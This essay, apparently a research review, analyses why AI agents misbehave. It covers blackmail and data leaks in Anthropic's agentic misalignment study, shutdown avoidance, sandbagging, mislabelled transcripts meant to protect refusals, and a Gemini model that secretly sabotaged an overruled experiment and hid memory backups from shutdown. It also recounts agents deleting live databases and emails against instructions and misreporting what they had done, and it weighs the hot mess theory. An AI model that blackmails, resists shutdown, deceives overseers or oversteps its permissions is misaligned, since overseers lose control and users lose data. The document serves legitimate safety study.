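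A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the distinction between wanting to finish a task and wanting to survive matters less than it seems, because an agent that concludes in each new task that it should stay on will behave much like one with a lasting wish to survive. One of the researchers replied that a goal set in a prompt is safer than one the model has in every task, because the user can add limits to the same prompt. They disagree about whether people can reliably control an agent with such written limits. The limits worked well in this small test, but the user knew in advance which action to forbid.

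### An imagined grader

A commenter on Palisade's post proposed a different explanation. Developers train reasoning models on many tasks that a program can grade automatically, so the models may behave as if a hidden grader were scoring every task. They would then favor whatever seems likely to score well over a plain request to allow the shutdown.

To test this, the commenter rewrote the prompt as a description of a scored task, in which the model earned points for the shutdown once the notice appeared. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once. The results changed little when the commenter added a warning, much like Palisade's, that the model would never run again. This time o4-mini avoided shutdown twice in 100 runs, and the other two models never did. The o3 result is the most informative because the commenter had adjusted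 the prompt by trial and error on the other two models.

Another commenter asked whether the models believe there is a grader, or know there isn't one and try to please it anyway. A model that believed there was a grader would resemble the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The rewritten prompt can't show which is true, because it changes what the imagined grader rewards instead of telling the model that there is no grader.

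### Blackmail with and without a goal to protect

Ambiguous instructions explain much less of the blackmail. The simulated blackmail by Claude Sonnet 3.6, described at the start, was a demonstration for Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". The main study tested 16 models in much the same position. In a second scenario, someone claiming to represent a rival company asked the model for confidential defence blueprints.

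Anthropic varied two possible motives. The emails said either that a new model would replace the current one that day or that none would. The model's instructions either gave it a goal, usually to serve American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction, or gave it no goal. With neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints in one run out of 100. The table gives results for some of the models in the other conditions, again out of 100 runs.

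| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When the model faced both replacement and a goal conflict, blackmail plausibly served its assigned goal, because its successor would pursue the opposite one. Anthropic had also written the emails to suggest that persuasion had failed and that no one else could step in. There is no real answer to whether the threat would have worked, because the executive was fictional. In the demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote that a threat might backfire.

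When the model faced only replacement, the emails described its successor as having the same priorities and performing better. Blackmail therefore made sense as a way to preserve the model, but not as a way to help the company. If a model blackmailed the executive because it expected this to help the company, it acted on a false causal belief.

The models gave different reasons. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the claim about the successor's priorities, called self-preservation critical, or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a wish to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. The mixture probably varies between models, since GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing once it had no goal to protect, while Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed.

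Self-preservation cannot explain the leaks in the last column, because the emails guaranteed the model's position and leaking would not have increased its influence. The models had no evidence that the request came from a rival company that shared their goal. If a foreign competitor had sent it, handing over defence blueprints would have damaged American interests. Anthropic compared trusting the request to falling for a phishing email. GPT-4.1 leaked the blueprints in almost every run.

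The models generally understood that they were doing wrong. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" in its reasoning and recommended it anyway. When Anthropic added direct prohibitions, including one on using personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking when it faced both a threat and a goal conflict fell from 96% to 75%. Clear instructions had almost eliminated sabotage of the shutdown script, but much of the harmful behavior remained here, so the models were not simply confused about what the company permitted.

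### When the model called the scenario real

Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, its responses called the scenario an evaluation in 64.8% of cases and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real but only 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

This suggests that Opus 4 behaved better when it thought it was being tested, but does not prove it. The model itself judged which runs were tests, and something else, such as how seriously it took the emails, could have influenced both that judgement and its action. Changing the model's suspicion directly is a stronger test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, in which researchers suppressed the internal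 activity that represents awareness of an evaluation. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so suspicion was responsible for some of its good behaviour, but the model still refrained in the great majority of runs.

Thinking that a situation is artificial does not always have this effect. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, distinguish a model that only notices an artificial setting from one that also works out what the test measures, and so can tell how to look good. In their experiment, Kimi K2.5 helped a company with an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model exposed the surveillance about equally often whether or not it had remarked that the situation might be a test.

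### Why Claude 4 blackmailed and later models stopped

Anthropic later concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that almost all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of conversations without tools. When the model was put in charge of an email account, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

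On this account, the model was neither confused about its instructions nor acting on a settled wish to survive. It may not even have firmly believed that blackmail would save it.

Attempts to train away the misconduct provide some evidence about its cause. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. The training mainly changed what the model was prepared to do, and didn't teach it whether blackmail succeeds or whether its successor could be trusted. This counts against false beliefs as the main cause.

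The 2025 rates no longer apply to Claude. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence of how they behave in other situations, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

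### Choosing harm without a mistake about harm

A test called ManagerBench removes most of the uncertainty about what the model believes. In each scenario, the model acts as a manager with a target to meet and chooses between two options. One meets the target but hurts people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and the other is safe but performs worse. The prompt states the consequences, so the model doesn't have to guess whether the harmful option will work.

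Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), in *MANAGERBENCH*, used 1,428 such scenarios and 1,012 control scenarios, in which the effective option damages only cheap, replaceable objects. The control scenarios show whether a model weighs harm or simply avoids anything that sounds bad. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages,

score = 2*HC* / (*H* + *C*)

where *H* is how often the model avoids hurting people and *C* is how often it accepts damage to objects. A model has to do well on both to score highly.

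| Model | Avoids hurting people | Accepts damage to objects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 |

When the researchers asked models directly how harmful the options were, their answers matched people's judgements. All the models also became more cautious when the harmful option affected more people. Simhi and colleagues concluded that the problem was the models' priorities, not their perception of harm. In the rule given earlier, the scenario fixes the advantage of the harmful act and the models estimate the harm *H* reasonably well, so they must be choosing the act because they give *H* a low weight *w*.

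A model that recognises harm when asked about it may not consider that harm while making a decision, as the Claude intrusions showed. Even so, ignorance is an unlikely explanation when the prompt explicitly describes the injuries. The results are from 2025, before the current generation of models.

Claude Sonnet 4 avoided hurting people in 96% of ManagerBench scenarios but blackmailed the executive in 79% of runs when it faced both replacement and a goal conflict. Its willingness to do harm therefore varied with the situation. In ManagerBench, the model chooses between two written options, which is much closer to the conversations Anthropic had trained it on than using an email account, as it did in the blackmail experiment.

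*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to agents with tools and harmless instructions. The researchers tried to exclude malicious prompts, broken software and lack of ability, so that any harm would come from the agent's own decisions. In one example, an agent that summarises patient records in an overwhelmed hospital sends them to an outside service to save time. They found such behaviour was common across 21 agents, but how often it occurred depended strongly on the role the prompt gave the agent and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real.

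### The methodological critique

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the earlier researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to the animals and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They warned that scheming research risked repeating these mistakes.

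*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, rebuilds a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model reads that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, it will lose knowledge through retraining and will not be deployed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get almost everything right. This looked like self-protection, but the prompt also said that the evaluators wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often inferred that they wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed the statement about what the evaluators wanted and made the retraining rule look like a note for developers, R1's rate of low scores fell to about 4–7%. The rate for o3 fell from about 32% to zero.

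The edits may have changed more than the model's view of what the user wanted. They also buried the rule in a longer document, and one version told models to ignore it, so models may have given the threat itself less weight. In a discussion of *Why did my model do that*, which covers the same experiment, a critic strongly disagreed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. The researchers replied that they were less confident about o3 because they could not see its full reasoning, and that they regretted stating their conclusion so strongly.

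The most reasonable defence of such experiments is that they show what a model can do, which a developer needs to know even if the behaviour is rare. That justifies looking for failures in contrived scenarios, but not calling those failures scheming. To learn the motive, researchers have to change one possible cause at a time.

### Newer models that knew what they were doing

In an experiment published in 2026, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of these cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the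 wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Only the stated consequence had changed, so much of the mislabelling must have come from what the models expected the label to do. No training run depended on the answers, so the false labels were futile. Some models also recognised in their reasoning that the honest answer was "non-compliant". When explicitly allowed to decline, most Claude models usually did, but several still gave false labels. The results do not show that other companies' models are more honest judges, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

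Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to classic scheming in a simulated AI laboratory. It objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, but its team overruled it. In one run, it reasoned that its colleagues would restart a cancelled job, so it secretly replaced a key file with zeros. The training finished normally but removed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions. Its plan had worked until then, and its beliefs about the software and its colleagues were accurate.

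Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario and openly in another 8. Of the other 11 models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and it did so in one run. Gemini suspected it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, so Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that the artificial setting contributed to its interference.

The same model produced a clearer sign of self-preservation. It had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, but when its operator asked it to wrap up its work, it first thought that it needed to back itself up, and it copied its memory files to a public site. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly made another. Neither an unfinished task nor a vague instruction easily explains this. But this is one transcript from a search for bad behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Nobody has yet reported the obvious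 control of telling the model that its memory is already safe and checking whether it still makes a copy.

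## Mistakes by agents in ordinary use

Agents also act on false beliefs during everyday work, such as sorting files or tidying an inbox. The known cases did less damage than the hacking incidents, but the evidence is thinner, mostly users' online posts and what the agents told those users afterwards. Nobody appears to have rerun these agents with corrected beliefs, so we have to judge from the circumstances whether a correction would have prevented the harm.

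### Wrong about the state of the system

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, tried Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. Gupta asked it to move some files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent issued a command to create the folder, assumed the command had worked, and started moving files. When it could not find the files, it told Gupta that it had lost the data and that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently".

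The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives Gupta's explanation that the moves overwrote all but one of the files. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. If an agent does this to several files in turn, each one replaces the last.

This explanation may be wrong. Gupta admitted knowing almost nothing about the Windows command and using an AI to help analyse the failure. In a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, one programmer objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another noted that the overwriting should have left one file behind, but the agent's listing did not show it. The evidence for the loss therefore comes from Gupta's and the agent's accounts, and the cause is unsettled. If the folder was missing, checking for it before moving anything would have prevented the harm, because the agent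 would have had no reason to move files to a folder it knew did not exist.

An agent's deletion of a company's database the same month is better confirmed. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and an instruction file barred the agent from making any without explicit permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

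What the agent believed is less certain. According to Analytics India Magazine, it told Lemkin that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and had assumed the command would be safe. That would be a false belief about what the command could destroy. But Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes another message, in which the agent reported that the database now appeared empty and inferred that something had cleared it since Lemkin's last login. If the agent's command had already run by then, the empty database resulted from the deletion and cannot have prompted it.

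Telling the agent that the database held live records would have removed its stated reason for thinking the command was safe, but not its willingness to break a rule that it could later quote.

After the deletion, the Replit agent made a second mistake when it told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring it was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation said a rollback would also reverse database changes, and when Lemkin tried one, it worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) accused the tool in its headline of telling "fibs galore", but nothing published shows that the agent knew its claim was false. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

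Confessions like these are weak evidence of what an agent believed earlier, because the model reconstructs its reasons from the record of the run, much as an outside reader would.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly believed that an order had already arrived, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. It eventually decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the simulation kept charging a small daily fee, the model mistook this for a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

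The only harm was to a simulated business. Reporting to the FBI would have been reasonable if someone had been stealing the money, so the problem was that the model misunderstood events, not that it was willing to do harm. Correcting its belief about the delivery would probably have prevented everything that followed. But by the time it wrote to the FBI, the relevant mistake was its belief that it had closed the business, and correcting the earlier belief would no longer have helped.

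The model is long out of date, but researchers still use the idea. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, that lasts a simulated year, and a version in which several agents compete. It also notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A low bank balance could come from bad prices or from a misread delivery date.

Some destructive commands may be slips that involve no false belief. A possible example is from December 2025, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation, based on the user's log, that the command named three project folders and then, by accident, the user's entire home directory.

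### A lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through a user's computer and accounts. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails without asking.

Yue explained, in an account reproduced by Willison (2026), that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the record of a long run. The shortened record still included the task of clearing out the inbox, but not her instruction to wait for approval. Claude Opus 4.7 also acted as though it had permission when it attacked a real company, but it had assumed something nobody told it, whereas Yue's agent had started with the right information.

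Restoring the instruction just before the first deletion would probably have prevented the harm. Goldman (2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. That inbox was much smaller, so the agent presumably still had the instruction in its context.

Yue tried to correct the agent once it had started. A screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, told it to stop a minute later, and told it again in capitals a minute after that. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer. Her messages may not have reached the model before it issued the next commands, in which case it did not disregard them. A model can respond only to messages that its harness has passed on, and the screenshot does not show whether that happened in time.

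The diagnosis also comes from Yue herself. Another user suggested that instructions to be proactive might have been the cause. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Reports also disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the number as hundreds. The lower figure fits the screenshot better, because one of the agent's commands spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

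### Wrong about how people will respond

The same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent had measured a 36% reduction in running time. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the submission because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then searched his contribution history and published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice. It also linked to the post on the closed submission.

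The most obvious purpose of the post was to get the code accepted. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The attack was futile because the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent, and would not have accepted it anyway. The attack also carried a risk for the agent, since Matplotlib's *Community management guide* allows moderators to ban a bot immediately.

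The agent could have appealed to the other maintainers, which would have been harmless. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account of the dispute, lists that appeal as something to consider next, after the agent had already published its attack. If it attacked first because it expected shame to work better than an appeal, it acted on a false belief about how people respond. It also misjudged why Shambaugh had refused, attributing his decision to ego and insecurity although he had given a different reason.

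In its account, however, the agent also said it wanted a permanent public record of the refusal and planned to build a case for "AI contributor rights". The attack served these aims better. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. If the agent wanted public sympathy more than it wanted its code accepted, it may have judged its audience fairly well, and telling it that the code had no chance would not have removed its reason to attack.

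A third possibility is that the agent was acting out a combative role, rather than attacking to achieve something. OpenClaw agents have a file that describes their personality, and this agent's file included "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back when necessary. *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?*, named after the agent's account, argues that the agent was following these instructions and mistook an ordinary refusal for intimidation. The file cannot be the whole explanation, because it also told the agent, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", not to be "an asshole". But if the agent was mainly acting out a role, better information about how maintainers react would have made little difference. The agent would have needed different instructions or a better understanding of what counts as intimidation.

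It is not certain that an agent made the decision. The anonymous person who ran it later came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The operator said they usually sent the agent only a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody has verified this account. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the probability that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was posing as an AI at 5%.

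### Why nobody knows how common these mistakes are

Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on what journalists and users choose to report. Yue's job made her story attractive to reporters, Lemkin runs a community of entrepreneurs, and Shambaugh wrote a series of detailed posts. Similar mistakes by agents working for less prominent people receive little attention. In the Gemini discussion, one programmer said that Claude deleted a whole file when asked to remove a single function. Another said that it deleted finished database code to rewrite it. Neither described a lasting loss, since the first agent undid its deletion and the second programmer routinely saved earlier versions.

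In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on a Google forum, a user reported that Google's Antigravity agent had wiped an entire hard drive. The loss is unconfirmed; the evidence is the user's report and an apology in which the agent blamed "a code error". That phrase does not show whether the agent mistook one location for another or wrote the command incorrectly.

The databases can introduce their own errors. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary, combines Gupta's lost files with an unrelated security flaw that could let attackers steal data, so anyone counting entries would count two problems as one incident. News reports can also be unreliable. Analytics India Magazine and Hackaday both stated as fact that Lemkin could not recover his database. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the matplotlib dispute because it contained quotations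 from Shambaugh that an AI had made up.

Even when people agree on what happened, they may disagree about whether to blame the AI. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* mentions a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after an AI tool reportedly deleted a hosting environment. Amazon attributed the outage to human error. Users often blame themselves. Yue called her case a "rookie mistake", and Grigorev, a developer who had suffered a loss with Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from "mistakes I made". A database that selects incidents by their stated cause could leave out all three.

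Developers can see much more of what agents do than journalists can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents' misbehaviour and distinguishes two kinds that involve no attacker and no hidden goal. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far its action's effects will reach, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve.

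Mistakes and overeager actions are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic classes one agent as overeager because it deleted shared branches of a code project after misinterpreting an instruction, but misinterpreting an instruction is also a mistake. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Anthropic did not publish the agent's reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether it wrongly believed it had found the right job or knew it was guessing. Anthropic's labelled collection of real overeager actions contained only 52 examples, drawn from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed.

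Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closest to a systematic count. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic counted harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, caused by an action the user had not explicitly requested. Such harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where an automatic check approved them.

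Anthropic included only sessions that its system had flagged, so these percentages do not measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. They also do not show how many of the harmful actions came from false beliefs. An agent that deletes live data because it believes the data is a test copy counts the same as one that knows the data is live and deletes it to save time.

Anthropic also described dangerous actions that its automatic check had blocked inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check stopped the commands before they caused any loss. Anthropic did not say what Claude thought it was shutting down, so Claude may have mistaken other people's jobs for its own, or it may have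 known they belonged to others and gone ahead.

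## Random error and shared false belief

Some researchers expect capable AI to fail mostly through random errors, which vary from run to run. If they are right, scheming agents and agents with settled false beliefs matter less than they seem to.

### The hot mess theory

The usual argument about misaligned superintelligence assumes that a very intelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", pursuing a single goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. In an essay, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, have conflicting aims and constantly sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

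To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey of scientists, mostly with a background in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others then ranked them all by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well one fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

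The survey measured opinions, and the participants disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot and noted that people may see a clever plan as incoherent because they do not understand it. Readers of the essay added that a thermostat may seem coherent only because it is easy to describe. They also suspected a selection effect, because an organisation that is neither clever nor well coordinated rarely becomes well known. A list of famous organisations could therefore show a trade-off between the two that does not exist among organisations in general.

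### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the right answer. Variance is how much single outputs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

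error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

In the simplest case, a model answers one question and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right with probability *p*, its average score is *p*. The target is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *p*, the probability of a wrong answer. Dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of *p*, which is the model's success rate on that question. The measure is undefined for a model that never fails.

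For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. Three invented models show what the result depends on:

| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the questions, always wrong on the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time on every question | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
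| Right 90% of the time on every question | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first two models are equally accurate but fail differently, and the measure reflects this difference. The last model is by far the most accurate and also has the highest error-incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues use this squared form for coding tasks, where they score every unit test (a small automatic check of the code) as passed or failed. For multiple-choice questions, their main results use a different split, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The model states a probability for each option, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The split is

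average error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

Here *D* is the KL divergence, *y* puts all the probability on the right answer, *f* is the model's stated distribution in one run, and *f̄* is its typical distribution. The researchers calculate *f̄* by averaging the log probabilities across runs, exponentiating them, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance.

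The two forms give different numbers. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% in half its runs and 10% in the others. Error-incoherence is 0.39 in the squared form and 0.42 in the KL form. If the model instead picks one option outright and is right half the time, the squared form gives 0.5, and the KL form gives about 0.95 with the tiny correction that Hägele and colleagues use to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The team found similar trends with both forms, and trends can be compared across them, but a single figure means little unless the reader knows which form produced it.

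### What Hägele and colleagues found

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question. In the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples shown before each question.

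Their most robust result is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Long reasoning often indicates a hard question, so they also split answers to the same question into two halves by reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. But telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself is probably not the cause. A run may become long because the model is unsure, and an unsure model is more likely to answer differently next time.

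Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The team also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

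Averaging groups of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions reduced variance in proportion to the size of the group but left bias unchanged. An agent usually cannot do this with its actions, because it cannot repeat an action such as deleting a database and average the results.

One of their examples is relevant to the shutdown experiments. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample. The researchers chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set, but it shows that a single transcript gives little evidence about whether a model has a settled wish to survive.

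Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They also concluded that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals, since training can instil those consistently.

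### Why a shared false belief counts as bias

Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective", but an agent can also fail consistently because it keeps acting on a false belief. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the July message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, largely because they shared a belief in a judge that did not exist. If each agent counts as one run and staying out of the attack counts as the right answer, their error-incoherence is below 0.1. On the scale from hot mess to misaligned optimiser, this is close to the optimiser end, although the agents were not pursuing a long-term goal of their own.

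The agents worked on different tasks and persuaded one another, so they were not independent runs. Low error-incoherence is therefore even weaker evidence of scheming, because agents that exchange messages can make consistent errors when one agent's mistake spreads to the others.

The paper further divides bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the designers wanted. This division does not isolate false beliefs either, because the first gap can come from a schemer or from an agent that has the right objective but is wrong about how to achieve it. Repeated runs cannot distinguish these two cases, but a belief-correction test might.

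High error-incoherence isn't reassuring either. In Anthropic's restarts from the unedited record, Claude Mythos 5 continued towards publishing its malicious package about 45% of the time, while the internal research model carried on in 94.5% of restarts. If holding back is the right answer, error-incoherence at that point was 0.55 for Mythos 5 and 0.055 for the internal research model. More than half of Mythos 5's error was therefore variance, but in the original run its package reached fifteen outside systems. An agent that did something irreversible in one run out of ten would score 0.9.

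### Objections and replies

The word "incoherence" caused much of the dispute. *The Hot Mess of AI* originally used it without qualification, and readers took it to mean that a model was muddled or unable to follow a plan. Soon afterwards, a forum post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accused the team of switching between this ordinary meaning and the technical one. A member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team later changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and apologised for a blog post they had written too hastily.

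The change of name does not answer the post's objection that a share of error does not show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever fails, but nearly all of its error is variance. The critic saw no reason to rule out that such a model would pursue goals against people's interests. The team replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time.

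That reply goes further than the measurements support. Error-incoherence compares separate runs, and a model could adopt a different bad plan in each run and then stick to it. The team member who proposed the new name acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within one transcript are consistent. Mythos 5 kept to its plan for more than 1,300 actions in one run, though many restarts would not have gone the same way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring reliability on long tasks, also assumes that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Variation between copies would still make it harder for them to work together towards an unintended goal.

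The critic also complained in the post that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". The team answered that a schemer fits the framework easily, as a model that consistently brings about an outcome its developers did not want. This is true of a schemer that has begun to act, but one that is still hiding gives the right answers on GPQA and fixes the bugs in SWE-bench, so it adds nothing to the bias. Its remaining errors would be honest mistakes, some of them random. The critic said in the discussion that such a model could look incoherent but friendly while someone was measuring it.

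The critic also argued that in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. The team pointed out that it rose in two of the three settings they highlighted, the survey and the small trained models, and concluded only that size does not reliably reduce it. The survey is weak evidence, for the reasons already given. The critic discounted the small trained models too, because their bias came from a lack of ability rather than an inclination to do something else. The team's cautious conclusion holds despite these objections, but the evidence does not support the stronger suggestion that smarter models tend to be less coherent.

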